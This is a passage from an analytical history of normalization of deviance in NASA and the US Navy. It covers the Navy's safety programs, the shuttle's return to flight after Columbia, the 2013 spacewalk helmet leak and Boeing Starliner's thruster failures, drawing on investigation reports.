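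Naval Reactors sets requirements that engineers can meet and seldom allows exceptions. NASA tended to set requirements as goals, knowing that designs would often fall short, and then signed waivers. Vaughan told the Columbia board that NASA had a friendly name, "in family," for something that was not supposed to happen, and that people on nuclear submarines called it a degradation of specification requirements.

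### SUBSAFE

In 1963 the nuclear submarine USS Thresher sank with everyone aboard. Two months later the Navy created SUBSAFE, a program to prevent flooding and make sure a submarine can recover from it. The Navy limited how deep a submarine could go and how it could maneuver until it passed an independent inspection.

SUBSAFE separates the people who set the requirements from those who manage cost and schedule. Sullivan (2003), a rear admiral whose office had authority over the technical requirements, described the program to a House committee that October. A program manager can choose only among options that the technical authority has approved. Another office checks that shipyards and contractors have followed the rules and can prove it. According to SpaceRef's *Space Station Incident Highlights Need For NASA Reorganization*, Sullivan testified that all SUBSAFE employees attended an annual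 session about the loss of the Thresher.

The table compares the three programs as they were in 2003. It draws mainly on NASA and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board.

| | Space shuttle | Naval Reactors | SUBSAFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular training on past accidents | None required | Challenger, Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and others | Thresher and Scorpion |
| Exceptions to requirements | Common | Rare | Rare |
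| Who settles a technical dispute | The program manager. Engineering and safety directors can appeal but have no veto. | The technical section heads, then the director | The program manager and the technical authority must agree, or their superiors take it up. |
| Where safety staff sit | In separate offices, with much of their money from the program | Throughout the organization, with a small reactor safety section that has no special veto | In a separate office that checks compliance |

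Naval Reactors and SUBSAFE were less alike than the board suggested. The board wrote that both Navy programs kept technical authority separate from program management in safety matters. But according to NASA, Naval Reactors settled disputes within its own chain of command and was organized more like the shuttle program than like SUBSAFE. Its project officers and technical heads all reported to the same director, so the balance between cost and safety depended heavily on that person. The program's rules did, however, make it hard to keep the director uninformed.

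### What the comparison can show

The Navy had a much better safety record than NASA, but its Challenger seminar cannot explain the difference. Naval Reactors had already gone more than 40 years without a reactor accident when the seminar began in 1996. With about 100 reactors running, only some 700 of the program's 5,400 reactor-years came between then and 2003. There were no accidents before or after the seminar began, so it is impossible to tell from the record whether the seminar made the program any safer.

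The Navy's program may have taken an interest in a book about ignoring small faults because it was already careful about them, while NASA had less reason to read it because it believed it had fixed its problems. The Navy's program also chose and trained its people with unusual care. Its director personally interviewed every officer who applied to operate a reactor, and new engineers at headquarters spent six months at a reactor school. With so many differences between the organizations, nobody can separate the effect of three hours on Challenger from the rest.

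The machines differ too. Naval reactors regulate themselves to some extent and have large safety margins, so the crew usually has time to respond when something goes wrong. NASA pointed out that a failure on the shuttle could lead to disaster much faster. Shuttles also flew for only a week or two at a time. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board estimated that the whole fleet had spent about three years in orbit in total, which gave NASA far less chance to find hidden flaws than the Navy had.

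These differences are smaller for SUBSAFE, because a submarine that floods at depth can be lost in minutes. SpaceRef reports that the Navy has never lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine to a safety or maintenance problem. USS Scorpion sank in 1968, five years after the program began, but it had not been certified. This record is probably the best evidence in the comparison that strict requirements and independent checks work. It is weaker evidence that training works, because the Navy introduced all of these measures together.

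NASA and the board both picked the Navy programs because they were known for reliability. Studying only successful organizations is as risky as studying only disasters, since some unsuccessful organizations may have had similar rules and training. Much of what NASA wrote about Naval Reactors also came from Naval Reactors itself, whose representative verified the description before publication.

Stronger evidence would be a case in which someone who took the seminar noticed a fault becoming routine and got it fixed because of what they had learned. Attendance figures cannot show that this happened.

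### Failures in the same Navy

The Navy's surface fleet later had its own case of accepted deviations. In June 2017 the destroyer USS Fitzgerald collided with a container ship off Japan, killing seven sailors. In August another destroyer, USS John S. McCain, collided with a tanker near Singapore, killing ten. The Navy's nuclear program had begun teaching its staff about Challenger 21 years earlier.

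The Government Accountability Office told Congress that 37 percent of the warfare certifications for cruiser and destroyer crews based in Japan had expired by June 2017. Commanders had let the ships sail anyway, under written plans for managing the risk, because demand for the ships was so high. These plans worked much like NASA's waivers. That December, the Navy's Strategic Readiness Review described the result as "normalization of deviation", nearly the same term as Vaughan's "normalization of deviance".

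Both destroyers ran on gas turbines, so neither Naval Reactors nor SUBSAFE was responsible for them, and the collisions are not evidence that either program failed. They do, however, show that a lesson can be well known in one part of an organization for two decades without protecting another part, where the crews were overworked and no independent authority kept unready ships in port.

A second failure was closer to SUBSAFE and involved a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, that made castings for the hulls of Navy submarines. According to the Justice Department, the foundry's director of metallurgy falsified strength and toughness results for more than 240 batches of steel between 1985 and 2017. She pleaded guilty in 2021. She had suggested to investigators that she changed some failing results because she thought it was "stupid" to test the steel at minus 100 degrees Fahrenheit.

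This was fraud, so it was not normalization of deviance in Vaughan's sense. But the foundry employee's reasoning would have been familiar at NASA, where people also came to think a requirement was stricter than the hardware needed. The Navy's separation of powers did not help, because its inspectors relied on the foundry's own test records. The fraud had gone on for more than 30 years when a colleague at the foundry noticed the suspicious results in 2017.

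## The shuttle program after the board named the pattern, 2003 to 2011

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's report made normalization of deviance, the habit of accepting known faults, part of the official explanation of a NASA accident. NASA's top officials were reading Vaughan's book, and the shuttle had 22 flights left. Those flights were the first test of how NASA would handle a known fault once its leaders had a name for this habit.

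### What the board asked for and what NASA built

The board made 29 recommendations and wanted NASA to carry out 15 of them before the next launch. It asked for a technical authority, modeled partly on the nuclear Navy, that would control technical requirements and waivers. The authority would have no responsibility for cost or schedule, and headquarters would fund it directly. The board also told the White House and Congress to take responsibility for how their budget decisions had affected safety.

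In July 2003 NASA's Administrator set up an independent panel, the Return to Flight Task Group, to judge the agency's progress on the 15 urgent recommendations. The table gives the main results from its *Executive Summary* (2005).

| What the board wanted | What NASA did | The panel's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A technical authority free of cost and schedule duties | Set one up under the Chief Engineer | In line with the board's intent, though some at NASA still resisted it |
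| Safety offices at the centers that report to headquarters | Restructured the headquarters office but kept the centers' offices under the centers | A deliberate departure from the board's intent |
| An integration office covering the whole shuttle | Reorganized the integration work | Better integration, but "worrisome gaps" in systems engineering |
| Emergency training for the Mission Management Team | Ran more than ten live simulations | Met |
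| A launch schedule that matched NASA's resources | Adopted new planning tools | Met |
| No debris from the tank | Removed the bipod ramps and added heaters | Not met |
| An orbiter better able to withstand debris | Made a few improvements | Not met |
| Inspection and repair in orbit | Built an inspection boom and tried several repair methods | Met for inspection, not for repair |

The panel found that NASA had met 12 of the 15 recommendations. It counted the reorganization as met because the board had required only a detailed plan before the next flight. NASA disagreed with the board about the centers' safety offices, and the panel sympathized. The agency had rejected central control of those offices after both accidents.

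NASA had also started building an Engineering and Safety Center before the board's report came out, after hearing that the board would recommend something similar. According to Vaughan, NASA then discovered that the center was not the technical authority the board had in mind, so it had to create that separately. Michael Griffin, who became Administrator in 2005, redesigned the technical authority so that it ran through the directors of NASA's centers and their engineering departments.

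The Engineering and Safety Center took on a job that followed closely from Vaughan's theory. Its staff began checking whether engineers had been right to judge recurring anomalies harmless, going back to the start of the shuttle program. A similar review in 2002 would have had to consider the foam. Vaughan doubted that the center had enough influence to overturn judgments NASA had relied on for years.

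### The culture program

NASA hired a consulting firm, Behavioral Science Technology, to change its culture. It had asked for bids on 16 December 2003, due by 6 January, and later extended the deadline by ten days. The winner had to show evidence of cultural change within six months and transform the culture within three years. Vaughan found it ironic that NASA was rushing to rid itself of schedule pressure.

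The firm began with a survey, which 40 percent of staff answered. Vaughan objected that a survey depends on insiders, who may not notice the assumptions they share. She still preferred her own idea of resident researchers.

Vaughan's main criticism was that the firm had reduced the board's findings to problems of communication and decision-making. The firm attributed the accident to barriers to communication, too much influence from past success, and decisions made outside the rules. Vaughan agreed with these causes but objected that the firm had left out the budgets, schedules and organizational structure behind them. The firm trained managers to listen and encouraged engineers to speak up. As of 2005, she wrote, NASA had not dealt with its beliefs about risk or with how it distributed power.

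This seems right but incomplete, and she wrote while the program was still under way. No consultant could have changed NASA's budget, and managers' failure to listen did contribute to the loss of Columbia. But the training could not give an engineer the authority to stop a launch.

### Seven members of the panel object

Seven members of the Task Group thought its list of met recommendations gave too favorable a picture. In *NASA Return to Flight Task Group Final Report*, Crippen, Daniel and colleagues (2005) wrote that old habits had persisted through the two and a half years of repairs. They thought many working engineers understood the board's message, but were disappointed in NASA's leaders.

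They objected especially to the phrase "best effort", which they kept hearing. When a requirement proved too hard to meet, managers tended to turn it into a goal and accept whatever the engineers had managed to do. Managers also set more than a dozen launch dates, each only a few months away. Engineers told the panel that they would have chosen different solutions if they had known they had two years.

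The clearest example was a calculation of whether the orbiter could survive the debris likely to hit it. Engineers divided the impact the orbiter could withstand by the impact they expected, so a result below 1 meant the expected impact was more than it could withstand. In February 2005 they presented results based on worst-case assumptions, and almost all were below 1. The next day managers heard that in such cases the program would use best estimates instead. By April the rule was that a best estimate of at least 1.5 would put a risk in the "remote" category. When one part of the tank scored 1.1, some participants still wanted to call its risk remote, and managers then announced that 1.5 was only a guideline.

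When the panel asked whether the tank would change once the final results were in, someone replied, "that's why we're changing the models so we don't have to change the tank." This looks a lot like the shifting limits on O-ring erosion, but it happened in months, and after NASA had read a detailed account of how such limits shift. The program later dropped the method when Griffin ordered an analysis based on probabilities.

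NASA also had trouble with its own ban on debris. It told the tank project to prevent impacts of more than 1,500 foot-pounds, but tests then showed that the carbon panels could not reliably withstand that much. By then, workers had modified tanks to meet the old limit. One proposal was to waive the requirement permanently for the tank. After this met resistance, another was to write an "exception" into the rules so that the tank would need no waiver.

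The seven members also wrote that the human spaceflight programs did not use Challenger as a case study, although many universities and other agencies did. NASA's leaders had discussed Vaughan's book at retreats, but that knowledge had apparently not become part of regular training. In simulations, some members of the retrained Mission Management Team still reasoned that they had seen a problem before. The seven wrote of the effort to get people to speak up that "more people were talking, but not many more were listening."

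Griffin had the statement attached to the panel's final report in August 2005. According to Government Executive's *Task force members rap NASA effort to return shuttle to flight* (2005), he said leaving it out would suggest NASA did not want to hear criticism, but he declined to endorse it before officials had considered all the panel's advice. William Readdy, who had led the return to flight, complained that NASA had not received the statement with the panel's findings before the launch, and that the members had rewritten it afterward. The members maintained that they had written all their observations before liftoff. If Readdy was right, some of the criticism may have been harsher because of hindsight, but the examples about models and requirements date from before the flight.

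The members praised one of Griffin's decisions. Ice on a pipe outside the tank was a known hazard, but the program had not treated it as debris that could destroy the orbiter. Griffin insisted that it do so and delayed the launch from May to July 2005 while workers installed a heater. He recognized the danger and had the power to stop the launch, a combination that was missing before both accidents.

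### STS-114 loses more foam

Discovery took off on STS-114 on 26 July 2005, and cameras showed a large piece of foam coming off the tank. It came from the protuberance air load (PAL) ramp, a long ridge of foam, shaped by hand, that shielded pipes and cables from the wind. NASA later said the piece was about 3 feet long and weighed about a pound. The piece that hit Columbia had weighed 1.67 pounds.

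The foam missed the orbiter. *Multiple Pieces of Foam Fly in Shuttle Launch, Forcing Fleet Grounding* reports that Wayne Hale, then deputy manager of the shuttle program, said the air at Discovery's altitude was too thin to sweep the foam back fast enough to hit it. "If this had happened earlier, it would have been bad," he said. Program manager Bill Parsons told reporters, "Call it luck or whatever, it didn't harm the orbiter" (PBS, 2005).

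Spaceflight Now reports that engineers knew before STS-114 that the PAL ramps might shed foam. The ramps had shed foam on STS-4 and STS-7 in the early 1980s, after which NASA changed the design and its rules for repairs. The Return to Flight Task Group's *Assessment of the CAIB Recommendations* records that NASA kept the existing design for STS-114 because it believed the ramps had "a satisfactory flight history", with no evidence of foam loss since then. Workers removed and resprayed 10 feet of one 38-foot ramp, but only to reach a joint underneath.

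Two years after the board criticized NASA for relying on past success, the agency did so again with the same tank and the same material. But NASA had watched the bipod ramp shed foam repeatedly, whereas it thought it had fixed the PAL ramps in 1983. Strictly speaking, its mistake with the PAL ramps was a poor inference from a clean record, not normalization of deviance. Someone looking only for repeated anomalies could easily have missed it.

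The seven members had criticized the same kind of argument in another case, where NASA decided not to pursue possible ice damage to doors on the orbiter's underside because earlier flights had caused no critical damage there. But although they were looking for misplaced trust in flight history, their statement did not mention the PAL ramps, the part that failed.

Hale, who soon became program manager, was frank about the mistake. *NASA's PAL Ramp Foam Problem a Lesson in Failure, Shuttle Chief Says* (2005) reports that he told a conference that PAL ramp foam had not been among the top risks NASA expected, and that "we thought we understood the mechanism for foam loss". Cowing's *Losing Discovery* (2012) quotes a later blog post in which Hale wrote about how hard-working and intelligent people "can miss the most obvious".

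NASA responded much better than it had to STS-112 in 2002, when managers kept flying. This time they grounded the fleet within days. Harwood (2005) reported in *Timing of fuel tank foam loss saved Discovery from big hit* that James Hallock, a member of the Columbia board, agreed with that decision. The next shuttle flew almost a year later, without PAL ramps.

### Looking for damage, repairing it and rescuing a crew

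NASA could not stop the tank from shedding debris, so it prepared to find damage and deal with it. On the second day of a flight, astronauts used sensors on a long boom to scan the nose cap and the wings' front edges. As the shuttle approached the space station, it turned over so that the station's crew could photograph its underside. NASA also had an agreement with the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which handles satellite pictures, and enough staff with security clearances to use them. With these checks in place, an engineer no longer had to prove that damage was dangerous before anyone would look for it.

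Repair was much harder because nobody had designed the tiles and carbon panels for repair in space. NASA had canceled a similar effort in 1980. The Return to Flight Task Group narrowly decided that none of the repair methods was mature enough to count as a practical capability for STS-114.

If repair failed, the crew could stay on the space station until another shuttle came for them. The panel considered this plan workable but expected that using it would end the shuttle program. NASA initially planned to have this option only for STS-114 and STS-121. During Columbia's flight, Linda Ham had said that nothing could be done about damage. The rescue plan gave managers a reason to look for damage, but also a reason to launch with a fault they had not fixed.

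### STS-121 and the votes against launch

For the next flight, STS-121, NASA removed the PAL ramps but left 37 smaller pieces of foam known as ice-frost ramps, which covered the metal brackets that held pipes and cables to the tank. Engineers had tried a new design, but it failed in a wind tunnel. They had also found that thick foam sprayed over other foam could crack underneath.

The heaviest piece of foam known to have come off an ice-frost ramp weighed about 0.09 pounds. Computer models suggested that pieces of up to 0.2 pounds might come off and, in the worst case, cause catastrophic damage. The program therefore classed the risk as "probable/catastrophic", meaning that such damage was likely at some point over roughly 100 flights. Harwood (2006) reports in *Officials tell reporters about 'no-go' shuttle launch votes* that no shuttle had ever flown with a risk that NASA formally called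 unacceptable.

The Flight Readiness Review took two days and ended on 17 June 2006. The room held about 250 people, and NASA provided overflow rooms. Bryan O'Connor, the head of safety, and Christopher Scolese, the chief engineer, voted against launching. Everyone else on the review board voted to launch. Bill Gerstenmaier, the head of space operations, pointed out that engineers were on both sides of the argument.

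O'Connor and Scolese recorded their votes by hand on the certificate of flight readiness. They added that they did not object to flying, because the danger was to the orbiter and not the crew. "I was no go. Period," O'Connor told reporters. He had written that he would not appeal, since the Administrator had already accepted the risk. A dissent would normally have led to a higher-level review, but Griffin had attended this one and given his decision there.

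Griffin explained his reasons at a press conference, recorded in SpaceRef's *NASA STS-121 Post Flight Readiness Review Briefing (Transcript)* (2006). He doubted that damage from the ramps was likely, because shuttles had flown 114 times with them and neither accident had involved them. He also argued that a damaged orbiter would still reach orbit, where the crew could wait for rescue. Without that option, he said, he would have had to think harder about launching. NASA had to finish the space station before the shuttle retired in 2010, and he was willing to risk an orbiter for that.

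The argument from 114 flights was weak. The engineers had called the damage probable over about 100 flights, but Griffin was asking whether it was probable over the next 16. If the chance of at least one loss in 100 flights was 50 percent, the chance of getting through 114 flights without one would still be about 45 percent (0.5^1.14), so the record did not contradict the engineers. Griffin's better point was that shuttles had lost less foam in flight than the models predicted. But he called this mismatch "a red flag" because it meant that NASA did not understand the foam as well as it wanted to.

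The argument from rescue was stronger, but a rescue shuttle would have flown with the same ice-frost ramps, and O'Connor admitted that launching it would be a tough call. Malik reported in *STS-121 Launch Dissent Stemmed From Risk to Shuttle, Not Astronauts* (2006) that the station could support nine people for more than 80 days. O'Connor called that "a real stress" and said it was "not like you've brought them home yet."

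Discovery launched on 4 July 2006 and returned safely.

### Whether the dissent worked

In several ways, NASA behaved as the board had wanted. Nobody called the ice-frost ramps in-family. Hale put them at the top of the risk chart because he thought a program manager should not accept such a risk alone. NASA had a team redesigning them and intended to fly the old design only a few more times. The objections reached the Administrator, who answered them in public, and the dissenters kept their jobs and thought they had received a fair hearing. Before the Challenger launch, by contrast, the managers who heard the engineers' objections never told the head of the shuttle program.

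The dissent did not change the decision. Griffin called what the safety and engineering offices told him "advice" and said the Administrator had to decide. The board had wanted a technical authority with the final word on technical requirements, but under Griffin a launch could go ahead even if the head of that authority voted against it. An Administrator may reasonably weigh risks that an engineer does not, but Griffin was also responsible for finishing the station by 2010.

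There were also early signs of the drift that Vaughan describes. O'Connor said concern about the ramps had been falling as engineers learned more, although NASA had not changed the design: "there's a little bit of a shift toward more comfort". Gerstenmaier showed reporters pictures of past foam losses and told them to expect similar ones, so that "we should not be surprised". O-ring damage had become routine in much the same way, although better data can be a good reason to worry less, and it is honest to warn the public about expected damage.

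At the press conference, Hale said the argument over risk categories, which had lasted about six weeks, reminded him of what Vaughan wrote in her book about engineers' attachment to process. This is unusually direct evidence that a manager had the book in mind while deciding about foam. But he cited it to explain a dispute over definitions, and did not say whether NASA might be getting used to the ramps. His decision to send the risk to his superiors is better evidence that he had learned from Columbia, whether or not the book influenced that decision.

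### Why learned lessons can fail

Vaughan argued in 2005 that an organization can repeat a pattern even after learning about it. Warning signs come one at a time, amid routine work, so people may not see a trend until it is too late. Insiders also have trouble seeing their own culture. A newcomer may object to a practice, hear the reasons for it and then go along. Much of the pressure on an agency also comes from outside. NASA could not set its own budget or national space policy, so it could still have to meet a schedule even if it understood exactly how schedules affect judgment.

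She added that reforms can make an organization more complicated, which creates new ways to make mistakes. In her view, NASA could make another accident less likely but could not rule one out.

Events at NASA supported parts of this argument. The decision to retire the shuttle by 2010 led the agency to abandon its long-term plan to strengthen the orbiter, and the deadline was one of Griffin's reasons for flying STS-121. In 2005, managers relaxed the debris criteria in small steps, each with a technical justification, and outsiders on the Task Group noticed, as Vaughan would have expected.

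NASA's later record is the best argument against her pessimism. The agency flew the shuttle 22 times between July 2005 and July 2011 without losing a crew or an orbiter. It grounded the fleet after STS-114, removed the foam that had failed and routinely checked for damage in orbit. Its leaders were still under pressure to finish the space station, but they openly discussed the risks they were taking to do so.

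The safe landings are weak evidence. NASA had lost two shuttles in its first 113 flights, and if the risk had stayed the same, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would have been about 68 percent ((111/113)^22). The changes in how NASA handled foam are stronger evidence, but they could also have come from the shock of losing seven colleagues, new cameras or close public attention, as well as from knowing about the normalization of deviance.

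The shuttle also retired before anyone could see whether the changes would last. The last one landed on 21 July 2011, less than eight years after the board's report. Ten years after Challenger, GAO auditors still found open discussion of safety at NASA, but Columbia was lost seven years later.

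## Two later NASA mishaps: water in a helmet and failing Starliner thrusters

On 16 July 2013, two years after the last shuttle landed, Luca Parmitano of the European Space Agency nearly drowned during a spacewalk. He was working outside the International Space Station with NASA's Chris Cassidy when water began to collect behind his head. He felt his way back to the airlock along his safety tether, and by the time he reached it the water covered his eyes, ears and nose. According to CBS News' *NASA vows to correct problems that led to dangerous EVA leak*, this was the most serious known incident during any NASA spacewalk.

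NASA called the spacewalk EVA-23, for "extravehicular activity". A Mishap Investigation Board led by Chris Hansen, the station program's chief engineer, finished its report, *International Space Station (ISS) EVA Suit Water Intrusion*, in December 2013. The investigators had Vaughan's idea in mind, and they thanked Mike Mullane, a former astronaut, for talking to them about "Normalization of Deviance". Mullane had been aboard Atlantis in 1988 when debris tore up its tiles.

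### The leak a week earlier

A spacesuit cools its wearer with circulating water, and a fan blows oxygen past the wearer's head. The oxygen picks up moisture, which the suit condenses and removes with a spinning drum. In Parmitano's suit, mineral debris had blocked the small holes in the drum, so water spilled into the ventilation loop and the fan pushed it into the helmet. NASA staff believed they had never seen this failure during a spacewalk.

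The same suit had leaked a week before. When Parmitano took off his helmet after EVA-22 on 9 July, the crew found between half a liter and a liter of water in it. Cassidy had seen no water when he and Parmitano were face to face at the airlock hatch, so the crew concluded that the water had entered the helmet while the airlock was filling with air. Parmitano had been leaning forward at the time, so he might have squeezed his drink bag with his chest and opened its valve with his chin.

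The bag held about a liter, so the explanation was plausible. A misheard remark made it more plausible to some people on the ground, who thought Parmitano had said "I didn't drink at all", while others heard "I didn't drink it all". If he hadn't drunk any, it was easier to believe that the bag had contained enough water. Mission Control accepted the crew's explanation, told them to use a new bag and did not mention the water in either briefing for the next spacewalk.

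The investigators could not find out why people who worked on spacewalks believed that drink bags leaked. The day after EVA-23, the crew filled Parmitano's bag and pressed on it, and nothing came out. A similar test of the first bag would have cast doubt on the explanation in time to postpone the spacewalk.

Two of the board's five root causes help explain why nobody ordered an investigation of the leak. The station program wanted astronauts to spend as much time as possible on science, so staff assumed managers would refuse requests for time on anything else. Several people also feared that reporting an anomaly would start a long investigation, find nothing important and disrupt preparations for EVA-23. Nobody asked the program's managers to investigate. The investigators wrote that lower-level staff were "in effect making risk decisions for the Program".

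NASA had built up its anomaly reporting after both shuttle accidents so that people would not overlook small faults. By 2013 the process had become burdensome enough to discourage them from reporting one. Senior managers had declined to log the foam loss from STS-112 as an anomaly in October 2002, but in 2013 people much lower in the organization avoided the label without being told to.

### The 24 minutes before Mission Control ended the spacewalk

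Thirty-eight minutes into EVA-23, the carbon dioxide sensor in Parmitano's suit failed. Moisture often caused such failures, but almost always near the end of a long spacewalk. Some controllers attributed the failure to the usual moisture and thought no more about it.

Six minutes later, at 12:41 GMT, Parmitano reported "a lot of water on the back of my head" and said he did not think it came from his bag. By 12:44 the spacewalk officer in Mission Control had suggested to a colleague that the water might be coming from the ventilation port, which was correct. But when Mission Control asked Parmitano about the source again, he guessed that it was the bag. At 12:51 he said that the water was not from the bag and was increasing. The officer asked colleagues whether to end the spacewalk.

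Parmitano then drank what was left in the bag, and Cassidy estimated there was half a liter of water behind his head. The flight director still thought the bag was the likely source. Over the next few minutes, people suggested other sources, including sweat, urine and the tubes of the cooling garment. Mission Control ended the spacewalk at 13:05, 24 minutes after the first report. Parmitano's radio started cutting out three minutes later, and then the sun set. His helmet came off at 13:38, with 1 to 1.5 liters of water inside.

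The drink-bag theory was dangerous because it implied that the leak was limited. A bag could release a liter at most, and the problem should have ended once Parmitano had emptied it, but the suit's life support system could have released more than four liters.

According to the checklist on the suit's cuff, an astronaut with excessive water in the helmet should contact Mission Control, but Mission Control had no flight rule for that situation.

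### Whether water had become normal

The board's fifth root cause was that "the occurrence of minor amounts of water in the helmet was normalized." Small amounts regularly got past the suit's water removal system. NASA knew the water could fog the visor, or mix with the anti-fog coating and irritate an astronaut's eyes. Because the water had never caused a serious close call, ground teams came to regard it as normal behavior for the suit. When Parmitano reported water, they discussed irritation and visibility but did not expect anything worse.

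This is close to what Vaughan described, but ground teams knew that a liter of water was far more than normal, so they needed a special explanation and blamed the drink bag. Normalization explains their lack of alarm better than it explains their wrong diagnosis.

The remaining root cause was a gap in technical knowledge. Engineers, controllers and safety staff expected a large amount of water to stall the suit's fan, as it had on the ground. They thought any water that reached the helmet would cling to its inside surface, but in weightlessness it clung to Parmitano's head. Universe Today reported that Hansen told journalists nothing had been hidden and that the problem was "a lack of understanding about the severity of the event."

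The investigators also looked at how long NASA kept suits in service between overhauls. In the shuttle years, technicians on the ground had overhauled each suit after one to three spacewalks. For the space station, NASA extended the interval to a year, then to two years in 2002, three in 2007 and eventually six. It justified the six-year interval with extra cleaning and recoating before launch. The board did not blame the longer intervals for the blocked drum, because nobody yet knew where the debris had come from, but it recommended an independent review of how long a suit could last.

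Of the four kinds of awareness, recognition was missing. Anyone on the team could have asked for the first leak to be investigated, and the flight director had full authority to stop the second spacewalk. Parmitano, on only his second spacewalk, did not want to end it over something trivial. The name for the pattern was available at NASA, but it entered the record after the event, when the investigators met Mullane.

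The near miss did not immediately change how people behaved. While drying out the suit some days later, the crew ran a vacuum cleaner on it and accidentally drew pure oxygen from the suit's emergency tank, which could have started a fire. NASA had not fully tested the procedure on the ground. Staff told the investigators they had felt pressure to use the next available slot in the crew's schedule.

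### Water in a helmet again in 2022

The board made 49 recommendations. One was to document and investigate every instance of free water in a suit, and another was to write flight rules for water in the helmet. NASA also taught the case to its own staff. *ISS EVA 23 Lessons Learned* (Hansen, 2019), a talk given at Johnson Space Center, included a section on EVA-22 headed "what did we miss?"

In March 2022 another European astronaut, Matthias Maurer, finished a spacewalk with a thin layer of water in his helmet. It was much less than Parmitano had found after EVA-22, and Maurer was never in serious danger. NASA nevertheless suspended all but emergency spacewalks and brought the suit to Earth for examination. Investigators found no broken hardware and concluded that hard work and the suit's cooling settings had probably produced more condensation than usual. NASA changed its procedures, added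 absorbent material to the helmets and resumed spacewalks in November.

In 2013 NASA had sent the same suit back out within a week, with a new drink bag. The contrast with 2022 is some of the best evidence in NASA's record that an organization can stop treating a fault as normal. But the evidence is narrow, because by 2022 everyone involved knew that water in a helmet could kill, and the recommendations dealt with exactly that fault. No one had to recognize a general pattern in an unfamiliar problem.

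### Starliner's thrusters

Boeing's Starliner gave NASA a less familiar problem. When the shuttle retired, NASA lost its own means of carrying astronauts to the station. In 2014 it awarded Boeing a $4.2 billion fixed-price contract for Starliner and SpaceX a $2.6 billion one for Crew Dragon, so that one spacecraft could fly if the other was delayed or grounded. Crew Dragon first carried astronauts in 2020.

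Starliner consists of a crew module and a service module, and only the crew module returns to Earth. Small thrusters on the service module steer the craft as it approaches the station. They sit in enclosures called doghouses, which trap heat. Tests before the first flight had shown that temperatures there "could exceed qualification limits", meaning the thrusters might get hotter than anyone had shown they could withstand.

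The table shows the three flights that followed. It draws on Aerospace America, The Space Review's *We failed them* and statements by NASA.

| Flight | What went wrong | What happened to the problems |
|---|---|---|
| December 2019, no crew | A coding error made the craft waste fuel, so it could not reach the station. Thrusters also failed. | NASA declared a "high visibility close call" and planned a review of Boeing's workplace culture. |
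| May 2022, no crew | Three service module thrusters failed, but the craft docked. | NASA and Boeing closed every anomaly before the next flight. |
| June 2024, two astronauts | Five service module thrusters failed during the approach, helium leaked, and a crew module thruster failed on the way home. | NASA brought the craft back empty and kept the main propulsion anomalies open. |

In a readiness update before the crewed flight, NASA quoted a statement that "All Orbital Flight Test-2 anomalies are closed", referring to the 2022 flight. Jared Isaacman, who became NASA's Administrator in December 2025, later said that the earlier investigations had often stopped short of the direct cause and "treated it with a fix, or accepted the issue as an unexplained anomaly." According to Aerospace America, he thought the direct cause had even been misdiagnosed in some cases.

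NASA then accepted the risk of more thruster trouble with astronauts aboard. The team that investigated the flight wrote that NASA did so "without resolving the core thermal qualification issues" and thereby misrepresented how serious the danger was.

Barry "Butch" Wilmore and Sunita Williams launched aboard Starliner on 5 June 2024 for a stay of a week or two on the space station. As they approached the station the next day, the flight software shut down five thrusters because their combustion chamber pressure was outside the set limits. The capsule could no longer move forward and had weaker control over pitch and yaw. Wilmore flew it by hand until controllers restored four of the thrusters, and then it docked.

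Finding the cause took more than a year. Emily B (2026) explains in *Starliner to Return to Flight by January, Fly Crew in 2028* that each thruster has a valve with a moving part called a poppet, which carries seals. Firing the thrusters in short pulses heated the valves. The seals swelled out of place, partly because a defect left them poorly held, and the displaced seals restricted the flow of propellant. Some of the oxidizer also boiled before it reached the chamber. Both effects reduced the pressure, so the computer treated each affected thruster as failed.

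Starliner mostly fits the definition of normalization of deviance. NASA had a written limit on thruster temperature, its engineers had evidence before 2019 that the craft might exceed it, and officials approved each flight anyway. But unlike the shuttle, Starliner had no long run of successful flights to reassure anyone, so something else must have persuaded NASA to fly a crew.

### The wish for two crew providers

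On 19 February 2026 NASA released a report of about 300 pages by an independent Program Investigation Team, which it had set up a year earlier. As Spaceflight Now (2026) summarized them, the root causes were:

- NASA's hands-off approach to the contract, which left it with too little knowledge of the spacecraft
- Boeing's weak systems engineering and its poor oversight of subcontractors, which left gaps in the testing of hardware
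- a culture in NASA's Commercial Crew Program that put the success of its providers ahead of technical rigor

The third cause came from a reasonable policy of seeking two spacecraft, so that a fault in one would not leave NASA without access to the station. That policy made Starliner's success a goal in itself. Isaacman wrote that witnesses commonly believed the program's managers "could only succeed if Starliner launched". NASA admitted in its statement on the report that the aim of having two providers had influenced engineering and operational decisions, especially during the mission and just after it.

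Vaughan would call this a culture of production. A second spacecraft would also make the station safer in the long run, so NASA's managers apparently did not see themselves as trading safety for a business goal. This made the pressure harder to resist than a simple deadline.

The program also faced deadlines. Isaacman said that more than 30 launch attempts had caused "cumulative schedule pressure and decision fatigue", according to Central Florida Public Media (2026). The investigators calculated that in the five years before the crewed flight, the program had been within six months of a planned launch for 41 months, or about two-thirds of the time. When a launch always seems a few months away, people are unlikely to start a repair that would take a year. Members of the Return to Flight Task Group had made the same complaint about the shuttle in 2005.

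Isaacman's judgments call for some caution because he was describing decisions made under his predecessors and has flown twice on Crew Dragon, Starliner's competitor. But the investigators finished their report in November 2025, before he took office, and based their findings about the organization on 66 interviews. Hindsight is a bigger problem, since the interviews took place after everyone knew how badly the flight had gone. The temperature warnings are stronger evidence because they came before the first flight.

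### Dissent during the flight

For three months NASA and Boeing argued over whether Starliner could safely bring Wilmore and Williams home. The investigators found that the discussions focused mainly on crew safety throughout but went badly. Engineers said they had too little time to study the data. The mission managers' meetings had no published agenda, so people attended all of them for fear of missing the one that would decide the crew's return.

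Some interviewees thought NASA and Boeing managers presented data too optimistically, as if they were lobbying. One said arguing the other side felt like "pushing a rock uphill". Others described shouting, and one called it "probably the ugliest environment that I've been in." Scientific American reports that people from outside Boeing and the Commercial Crew Program felt particularly excluded.

Some also felt that NASA had to show that Starliner was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show that it was safe. The burden of proof had been reversed in the same way before the Challenger launch and during Columbia's flight. NASA had known about this problem for years, but it happened a third time.

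The management scholar Michael Roberto studied Columbia with Amy Edmondson and Richard Bohmer. They argued that leaders tend to play down ambiguous threats and make it hard for experts to share bad news. In *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure*, Roberto (2026) writes that many of the same challenges seem to have led to Starliner's problems.

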